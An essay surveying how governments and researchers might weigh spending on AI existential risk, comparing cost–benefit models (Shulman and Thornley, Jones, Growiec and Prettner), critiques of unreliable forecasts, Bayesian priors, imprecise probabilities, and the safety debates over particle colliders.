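Many people who want precautions against AI say their case doesn't depend on infinite losses or tiny probabilities. They think the risk is of ordinary size, and that a government can decide what to spend on it the way it decides what to spend on road safety.

### Large stakes at ordinary odds

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people dismiss gambles with very large payoffs as forms of Pascal's wager. He argued that the wager's flaws are its tiny probability and the rival gods, not the size of its payoff, and that a large payoff is not a sign of either flaw. One of his examples was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Its supporters speak of a thousand extra years of life. That figure is not evidence about whether revival will work, so someone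 who doubts them has to argue that revival is unlikely.

A comment headed *Pascal’s Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* cautions that a person making a finite version of the wager may have overstated the probability, because the argument works only if the probability is high enough. Pointing out that a stated probability is not tiny therefore answers the charge of Pascalian reasoning, but it doesn't show that the probability is right.

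Ozy Brennan applies Yudkowsky's point to AI in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade, and they gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Nobody multiplied a minute probability by the population of the far future. Brennan thinks these figures are too high and would say 1 per cent if forced to pick a number, but that is still an ordinary probability, roughly the chance that a person has red hair. Brennan admits that people who look into the danger and find it slight go on to other work, so the answers are poor evidence of its size.

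People also take precautions against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in several hundred thousand hours of flight, yet airlines make pilots rehearse a failure on take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of a collision in any century is perhaps one in a million or less. A critic who thinks these precautions cost too much would have to show it by comparing the costs with the benefits. The risk estimates are well supported, by maintenance records for engines and by counts of asteroids and craters for collisions. A mugger's claim has no such support, and an estimate of its probability, such as 1 in 10¹⁶, could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of the risk from AI are much higher than those for engines or asteroids, but the evidence for them is weaker.

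### The price of a small risk

American agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. Economists estimate it by asking people how much they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million.

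According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the main figure used by the US Department of Transportation for 2021 was $11.8 million. Prices have risen since then, so $13 million is a reasonable round number. The United States has about 340 million people. If a precaution lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, its value to Americans is

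0.001 × 340 million × $13 million = $4.4 trillion

A precaution that costs $100 billion breaks even when

Δ = $100 billion ÷ (340 million × $13 million) ≈ 0.000023

or about 2 in 100,000. This sum leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born.

The method has a limit because people cannot keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows. Cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $13,000 to each American, which many could pay over several years. To escape certain death, each would have to pay $13 million, which hardly anyone has. The figure also comes from choices people made about their own deaths, in a world that would carry on without them. If they care whether humanity survives, it understates the value they place on preventing extinction.

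### A package for three catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley use this method to assess a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they take the risks over the next century to be 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

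1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85 per cent a decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their programme includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. They then use the department's lowest value for a life, $7 million, and discount the benefit at 7 per cent a year, as if all of it arrived at the end of the decade:

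0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The programme passes the cost–benefit test, and about four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits are over 20 times the costs under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic: the department's main figure, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a cut of 0.5 points.

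The 0.1-point figure is the weakest. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. This explains what the figure means but provides no evidence for it. On their cautious inputs the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if it achieved only half of what they claim.

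Parts of the programme are easier to justify than the whole. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. Judging from history, such pandemics occur about once a century, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. However, the AI research costs at most $10 billion, so even on the cautious inputs it would have to reduce the risk by only 1.5 in 100,000 to justify that cost.

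Shulman and Thornley also answer Munthe, who asked what could justify spending only a moderate amount on preventing extinction. They argue that a policy based on the value of all future generations would impose extreme burdens on people now alive, and that voters would reject it. Cost–benefit analysis limits spending to roughly what citizens are willing to pay. For measures that would do little for present people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, a government could count what citizens would pay out of moral concern. If Americans would give $5 each a year, that would fund $1.65 billion of such work annually.

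They expect further spending to achieve much less, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

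This is a good reason for a democratic government to stop at a moderate amount. It will not satisfy someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake, because she will ask why the preferences of people now alive should decide the matter. Shulman and Thornley's practical reply is that a government following ordinary cost–benefit analysis would already buy most of the available reduction in existential risk.

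### Jones's model, and a problem with its units

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans responded by cutting their economic activity, and lost nearly 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

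In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety during the years before a single moment of danger. If *s* is the share they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 per cent for the risk. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk.

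In his full calculation, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best choice under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was small and the spending ineffective. So in his model, the possibility of extinction does not automatically justify spending to prevent it.

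Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, however, does not pass the break-even rule. Average GDP per person is about $85,000, so ten years of this spending would cost each person about $134,000. It would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

The discrepancy appears to come from the units. The model treats one unit of income as ten years of GDP when it calculates what spending achieves, but as one year of consumption when it calculates what a life is worth. This makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. If both calculations use annual units, the best choice on Jones's main assumptions is to spend nothing, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 2 or 3 per cent. The same correction lowers the result of his short formula from 1.8 per cent of GDP a year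 to about 0.2 per cent.

That would still be about $50 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley estimated total spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year when they wrote. Jones also chose 1 per cent as a conservative figure for the risk, and the medians he cites from a survey of AI researchers are 5 or 10 per cent. A large budget may therefore be justified, but his main assumptions do not support it.

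The reason these assumptions fail is that they make safety spending so ineffective. The following table shows how much risk $100 billion would remove.

| | Reduction in risk from $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious estimate | 25 in 100,000 |
| Needed to break even, at $13 million a life | 2.3 in 100,000 |
| Jones, main assumptions | 1.2 in 100,000 |

The comparison is rough, because Shulman and Thornley's programme covers three dangers and the catastrophes they consider leave survivors. But the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 20, and the break-even point lies between them. Both papers use similar values for a life, and neither has measurements of how much risk a dollar removes.

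### How much risk growth is worth

The sums so far take it for granted that someone will build the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction an ideal planner would accept in return for the wealth that AI might bring. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their scheme, disaster requires that such AI arrives (*p*₁) and takes over the important decisions (*p*₂). It must then either have the wrong goals from the start (*p*₃) or begin with good goals and later fail to correct them (*p*₄):

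*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each probability is one half, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner say experts have not yet estimated the four parts separately, and they offer their own values only as illustrations.

To find the acceptable risk, they compare welfare in a world that continues without a takeover, *W*₀, with welfare in a world where a well-behaved AI makes everyone rich, *W*ₐ. If extinction is immediate when the AI has the wrong goals, and counts as zero, the planner is indifferent when

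*W*₀ = (1 − *p*₃) × *W*ₐ

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the following table, the economy grows at 30 per cent a year with the AI and 1.75 per cent without it, and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| Moderately (logarithmic utility) | 45% |
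| Faster (risk aversion of 1.5) | 0.28% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 2) | about 0.001% |

(The text of the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

In the last two rows, utility has an upper limit, which makes an enormous prize worth less, as it did with the mugger's offer. If people are already well off, even unlimited wealth can add little to their welfare, while extinction would take away all of it. Growiec and Prettner prefer these rows because most studies of individual behaviour find risk aversion above 1. They admit that nobody knows whether the figure for how a person spreads spending over her lifetime also applies to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

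They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But a planner can be right to refuse a 1 per cent risk even if no safety research would reduce it. Whether research is a good investment depends on Δ, which the table does not include.

### Whose action makes the difference

A reader who works in AI safety replied to Brennan with a better version of the Pascalian charge. Even if the danger is considerable, a typical person's influence on it may be vanishingly small. The break-even rule supports this objection, because it depends on Δ, not on the overall probability. Suppose an election is evenly balanced and a stranger offers to swing it by telepathy for $5. The chance that the worse candidate will win is 50 per cent, but the chance that paying the stranger will prevent it is minute. Similarly, citing a 10 per cent overall risk from AI does not answer someone who doubts that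 a particular donation will reduce it.

Whether a difference is too small to justify acting depends on who is acting and how much the action costs. The costs below are invented, and the value of avoiding extinction is again $13 million for each of 340 million Americans.

| Who acts | Cost | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, over a career | $10 million | 1 in 440 million |
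| One laboratory, on extra testing | $1 billion | 1 in 4.4 million |
| One government, on a national programme | $100 billion | 1 in 44,000 |

Voting is a comparable case. In an election with 100 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote might be about 1 in 100 million, though it is higher in a close race and far lower in a one-sided one. If the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million people, one vote is worth $3,400 to the country on average. That is a good return on an hour's time, and few people think that someone who votes for this reason is being taken in by Pascal's mugging.

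The researcher needs an even smaller chance of making a difference than the voter has. If 10,000 researchers together reduced the risk by 1 percentage point, each researcher's equal share would be 1 in a million, which is 440 times what she needs. If they reduced it by only a hundredth of a point, her share would be 1 in 100 million, which is still enough.

But the voter can be much more confident of her figure. She knows how officials count the votes, she can look at polls and past elections, and her ballot counts for the candidate she marks. The researcher has to assume a total for the whole field and divide it by the number of people in it. Many voters would also reject the comparison, because they vote to keep democracy working and would vote even if their ballot could not decide the result.

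A laboratory is in a different position, because the danger may come from its own product. Suppose that a new system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and that extra testing would catch one dangerous system in a hundred. The testing reduces the risk by one in a million. By the figures above, that justifies spending $1 billion. The reduction is smaller if a competitor would soon release a similar system untested. Shulman and Thornley add that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a dangerous system. A careful laboratory may therefore have little effect unless it persuades the others to be careful too.

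Governments can require testing from every laboratory in their territory, and several governments acting together can do more. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Under their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

The charge that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging is therefore least convincing when made against governments. A reduction of 1 in 44,000 is more than 20 times the regulators' one-in-a-million threshold for cancer risk. The charge is more serious for an individual, who may reduce the risk by only millionths or billionths. But if everyone with a small effect refuses to act, the problem of the ten million donors arises again.

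### Future generations and later risks

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the much larger sums that some longtermists produce by counting future generations. One of his arguments is that if every century is dangerous, surviving this one gains less than it seems to, because humanity may still face other dangers later.

Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century and each future century is equally valuable. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more centuries. If a precaution halves this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged, the expected number rises to 4.5. If the risk is 2 per cent a century, the expected number is 49, and halving this century's risk raises it to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases. On these assumptions, halving this century's risk is no more valuable when the estimated risk is higher,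 and its value is far from astronomical.

Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, halving the present risk gains about 1,000 centuries in expectation. But they need a reason to think that the risk will fall by a factor of 2,000 and stay low for a very long time, and someone who expects ever more dangerous inventions has less reason to think so.

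Thorstad's argument does little to weaken the sums that count only people now alive. An American aged 40 has perhaps 40 more years to lose, and the risks of later centuries do not affect her. One advantage of Shulman and Thornley's approach is that they do not need to predict how dangerous the distant future will be.

### When the size or sign of Δ is unknown

Estimates of Δ are guesses, and choosing the project with the highest estimate introduces a bias that Brennan calls the optimizer's curse. That project is probably good, but its assessors are also likely to have made mistakes in its favour. Suppose the average project reduces the risk by 2 in 100,000 and one project is estimated to reduce it by 10 in 100,000. If real differences and errors contribute equally to the variation between estimates, and both follow a bell curve, the best forecast for that project is 6. If nine-tenths of the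 variation is error, the forecast is 2.8. The correction is largest for speculative projects, but it doesn't reduce the estimate to zero when there is good reason to think the average project does some good.

The problem is worse if Δ may be negative, meaning that a measure may increase the danger. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions better also makes them more profitable, which may speed up the race to build dangerous ones. Restrictions in one country may move the work to a less careful one. Jones cites a paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that faster growth may sometimes be safer, because it gets humanity through a dangerous period more quickly. People who work on AI safety disagree about which measures increase the danger, and Shulman and Thornley report similar disagreements among experts on nuclear weapons.

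Suppose a government is considering a $100 billion programme that will either reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or increase it by the same amount. The value of the programme depends on how confident the government is that it will help:

| Confidence that the programme helps | Expected change in risk | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 points lower | $880 billion |
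| 51% | 0.002 points lower | $88 billion |
| 49% | 0.002 points higher | −$88 billion |

The programme breaks even at a little over 51 per cent. Large stakes therefore make the decision very sensitive to small changes of opinion, as they did with Elster's television signals. Probably nobody can reliably tell 49 per cent from 51 per cent, so a government in that position has no good reason to choose either option.

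In that case the government can spend part of the money on finding out whether the programme would help or do harm. If it considers the two equally likely, a $1 billion study that settled the question would have a 50 per cent chance of showing that the programme is worth $4.4 trillion and costs $100 billion. If the study showed that the programme would do harm, the government would lose only the $1 billion. Real studies are less conclusive, but the potential gain is so large that even a fairly unreliable one could be worth its price.

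The government can also prefer measures that are unlikely to backfire. Checking wastewater for new pathogens is very unlikely to cause a pandemic, and it would help against natural outbreaks even if nobody ever engineered a disease. By this standard, independent testing of AI systems before release is easier to defend than research that makes them more capable, although testing could also do harm if a pass made people overconfident. Continuing to build AI without these measures also affects the risk in ways nobody knows exactly, so doing nothing does not avoid the problem.

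## The view that estimates without a track record should not guide decisions

A cost–benefit calculation about AI needs a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has measured one. Some critics think guessing the probability is worse than leaving it out. Their view resembles an objection to Pascal, whose argument requires the bettor to have some credence in God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone with no evidence either way might rationally assign no probability at all, because assigning even one half would be "to feign having evidence that one in fact totally lacks". A person who has tossed a coin a thousand times and a person who has never seen it may both say the probability of heads is one half, but only the first has evidence for it. If the bettor's credence is undefined, so is the expected value of wagering, and Pascal's main argument cannot be made.

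*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes, as is the case with the most advanced AI. This is a serious problem for an analyst who wants to add up the risks from every route to disaster, but less so for one who asks only whether humanity will survive the century, because that question has only two possible answers.

### No reference class, no theory, no record

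The strongest modern case against using such estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that nobody can justify the existing figures for AI to a sceptic, though they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They consider three ways someone might try to justify the figures.

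A forecaster could estimate a risk from similar past cases, known as a reference class, as insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction through AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

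A forecaster could also use a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress and what governments do.

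That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But predicting elections well does not show that someone can predict an alien landing, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have been tested on. The estimates also differ by a factor of 100 or more, even among people who spent months trying to persuade each other.

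Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster with a good record can still have a habit of exaggerating small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before the first forecaster had a 95 per cent chance of scoring better. Under another common scoring rule, the number is about a trillion.

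The numbers are this large because only one question in a hundred distinguishes the two. A test made up of rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance, and she is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will happen. If none does, she has probably been exaggerating. Even that test would not show that her skill extends to AI, so the lack of similar cases is the more serious problem.

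Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. They know there are also reasons why forecasters might give estimates that are too low, but they leave these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They believe a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

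That principle covers only what a government may do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies, so a laboratory could still use one to decide how long to test its own product. The principle also protects only one side of the dispute. People exposed to a danger they never agreed to could ask the developers to justify themselves too.

### Policies that need no probability

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Many of these would increase resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples are early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They call such measures "no regret"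 policies. They also want governments to judge every AI policy partly by whether it produces better evidence.

This approach is close to Pascal's argument from superdominance, which also works without probabilities. A policy that helps whether or not AI threatens humanity is a good choice for people who disagree completely about the threat. But Pascal's opponent objects that he may be wagering too much, and the same objection applies here. An early warning system costs money that could have paid for something else, and the government may well regret buying it if there is never anything to warn about. The approach therefore works best for measures that are cheap or have other uses, though it doesn't show how much to spend on them.

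This approach also gives no guidance when a measure reduces one danger and increases another. Narayanan and Kapoor say that publishing AI models openly spreads power and helps people defend themselves, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers could have the opposite effects. They cautiously recommend open models, with a readiness to change course, and reject the restrictions. It is hard to see how they can prefer one danger to the other without some view about which is more likely. A reader of their first essay raised a similar objection, asking how they know that restricting AI development would be "likely to increase" the risk of extinction if nobody can forecast that risk.

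Their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, makes a better argument for the same conclusion. It argues that restrictions based on harms that have not yet happened need a stronger justification, especially where less restrictive measures would also work. It adds that openly published models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. If so, Δ is small and the restrictions may not be justified, even if the threat is quite likely. But this argument also needs an estimate of how much those months would improve safety.

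The 2025 essay also distinguishes what it calls speculative risks, for which further research might show that the true risk is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor put an AI takeover in the same category. The possibility that a risk is zero is a good reason to look for evidence, but not to treat the risk as zero in the meantime. The 2 per cent estimate was useful before the further measurements because it showed that they were worth making.

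### Pulling weak estimates towards a sceptical starting point

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts rough estimates but would give them less weight. He explains why in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose a new restaurant has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more, and rightly. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, allows for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, all with the site's average score of 3.66. If we do the same for the restaurants, we get:

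New restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97

Older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70

The imaginary reviews represent a prior, the view a person holds before seeing the evidence. Karnofsky proposes the same correction for estimates of how much good an action will do. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the corrected figure is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its typical error). In the following example, the prior is that an action has a value of 0, give or take 1, and someone then estimates its value at 10.

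| Typical error in the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

The correction barely changes a precise estimate but gives a very rough one hardly any weight. Karnofsky uses this result against Pascal's mugging. If a stranger claims that paying him is worth *X*, and the typical error in that claim is also *X*, the corrected value is *X* / (*X*² + 1). This value falls as the claim grows, from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

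The argument for heavily discounting large claims depends on two assumptions. The first is that an estimate's error grows in proportion to the size of the claim, which is reasonable for a stranger's threat but not for the forecast of an astronomer who has tracked an asteroid. The second is that the value of actions follows a bell curve, which makes actions hundreds of times better than usual practically impossible before any evidence is considered. If that value has a fat tail instead, as wealth does, a large claim deserves less of a discount.

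Karnofsky was mainly criticising people who ranked charities by such rough sums alone, including those who favoured work against extinction at "any imaginable probability of success". The correction answers them well, but it is less decisive against someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 after careful study. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1 in 10,000 and considers the 1 in 10 estimate exactly as reliable as her own. If she averages the two as powers of ten, she ends at about 1 in 300. If she had started at 1 in 100, she would have ended at about 1 in 30.

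So the choice of prior matters a great deal, and it is hard to justify. GiveWell admits this for charities in its post. The prior for a deworming charity could come from other deworming charities, from health charities, or from charities in general, which is the reference class problem again. A sceptical prior about AI also needs a reason, such as the long record of new technologies that did not destroy humanity, and the relevance of that record is open to dispute.

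### Deciding with a range

A government that declines to name a probability must still decide whether to take each precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but somebody had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers must work with rough and contested probabilities. The *Challenger* engineers could at least examine seals from earlier flights, so their figures had a firmer basis than any for AI.

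A rough probability can be a range instead of a single number. Some philosophers and statisticians represent weak evidence this way and call the range an imprecise probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1 million units and its probability is between 0.01 per cent and 10 per cent. Two precautions, one costing 1 unit and the other 1,000, would each remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size.

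| Probability of catastrophe | Benefit of either precaution | Net value at a cost of 1 | Net value at a cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | −990 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 999 | 0 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,999 | 9,000 |

The cheap precaution breaks even at a probability of 0.001 per cent, which is below the whole range, so the government should take it without settling on a figure. If it refuses because no estimate is reliable, it acts as if it were sure that the risk was below 0.001 per cent. The expensive precaution breaks even at 1 per cent, which is inside the range, so it may or may not be worth its cost. Someone who considers the two ends of the range equally likely has an average probability of about 5 per cent and would take the expensive precaution as well, although the equal weights are also a guess.

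Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to show how much of a probability comes from ignorance. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Since one of those three sides has a star, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you are sure of only one star among the six sides, so your "belief" in a star, in the technical sense, is 1/6. Four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you had seen all six sides, all three numbers would be the same.

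The same distinction applies to forecasts about AI. Lohn points out that a person who gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance may have strong evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe and three-quarters against, or hardly any evidence, divided in the same proportion. In his example of the second case, belief is 0.1 per cent and plausibility is 99.7 per cent. A minister who hears an estimate of 25 per cent should want to know which kind it is. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always the lower and upper limits of a probability, especially when experts contradict each other. Even when they are, a range that wide justifies only precautions that impose very little burden for the protection they give.

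### The colliders

Physicists had a similar argument about two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Critics feared that the collisions might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. They also feared that the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a black hole that swallows the Earth.

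The main argument for safety came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce, and these bodies are still there. But anything dangerous made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed, while a collider might leave it almost at rest, with more time to do harm. For RHIC, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where strangelets could slow down and end up inside stars. Such strangelets would make stars explode, so Dar and colleagues used the number of explosions astronomers see to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

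The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the risk assessments in 2000. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that one must weigh a probability by the size of the loss. If we know only that the chance of destroying the Earth is below 2 in 100,000, the expected loss could be as high as 100,000 people now alive. If future generations count, he puts the figure very roughly at 10 trillion. Even a limit of 2 in a billion per year would allow about 12 expected deaths a year among 6 billion people.

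These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. Kent discusses Pascal's mugging because he does not want every new hypothesis to halt research. He says that anyone acting on a tiny probability of an enormous effect first needs a lower limit for the probability, an upper limit for the effect, and a survey of other hypotheses with equally large expected effects. A physicist who wants to run an experiment has to show that the risk is below some upper limit, but someone who wants large sums spent on preventing a disaster has to show that it is above some lower limit, which the collider reports did not provide.

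*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the RHIC argument also contained a mistake. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they found an even lower risk, below 1 in a trillion per year. But by then RHIC had been running for five years based on a flawed report.

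The LHC report gave three layers of argument that black holes made by the collider would not endanger the Earth. First, according to several theories, they would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, and the Earth has survived. The collider's could be dangerous despite this only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which physicists thought unlikely. Third, even if they did lose it, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

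### When the safety argument may be wrong

The LHC physicists published no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The danger could be ignored if that figure were right, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues turn this point into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The full probability is

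P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. Then

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

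The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received the scrutiny that the best ones do. The RHIC argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one kind of lithium.

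Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think this is too bold to assume without further argument, and want more analysis before the safety report is treated as final.

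The weak point is the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed, and they admit that people have very little idea what that chance is. An error in a proof that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. If the chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example would fall to about 2 in a billion. A second safety argument also lowers the total, if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, would all fail in only one case in a million. The three layers of argument in the LHC report share some physics, so together they are less reliable than three independent arguments, but more reliable than any one layer alone.

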